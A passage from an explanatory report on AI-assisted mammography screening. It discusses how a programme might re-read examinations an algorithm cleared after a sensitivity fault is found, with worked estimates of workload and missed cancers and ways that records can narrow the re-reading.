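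Staff who read the audit could also form part of the reserve. Two radiologists making 9,000 readings a year between them would cover less than a sixth of the 60,000, but they would stay in practice at reading mammograms that look normal.

### Re-reading examinations already cleared

Switching off the algorithm protects only women screened afterwards. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to tell users about a fault and what to do about it, but its surveillance articles don't settle whether a hospital must re-read earlier examinations or inform the patients.

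Suppose the example programme detects Fault B after 18 months, the average for a chart of cancers found at screening. By then the algorithm will have cleared 90,000 mammograms containing about 95 visible cancers, 63 of which it missed because of the fault. Some of the 95 will already have caused symptoms. Reading all 90,000 mammograms once would take 19 radiologists a year at PRAIM's pace and would take time away from current examinations. If the radiologists caught 85% of the cancers, they would read about 1,100 mammograms for each cancer they found.

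Re-reading the most recent mammograms first brings diagnoses forward the most. With screening every two years, a woman whose mammogram the algorithm cleared last month would otherwise wait nearly two years for her next one, while a woman cleared 18 months ago is due back in six months.

Good records reduce the number of mammograms to re-read. If the equipment log ties the fault to one machine, the programme has to re-read 9,000 mammograms instead of 90,000, and the date of the change shows where to start. If an update to the algorithm caused the fault, the manufacturer can run the previous version on the stored images, and radiologists can read the ones that version would have sent them. If the update had not changed the scores of healthy breasts, radiologists would have little more than the 63 extra cancers to read. This shortcut doesn't work for a new mammography machine, because no version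 of the algorithm has a known sensitivity on its images.
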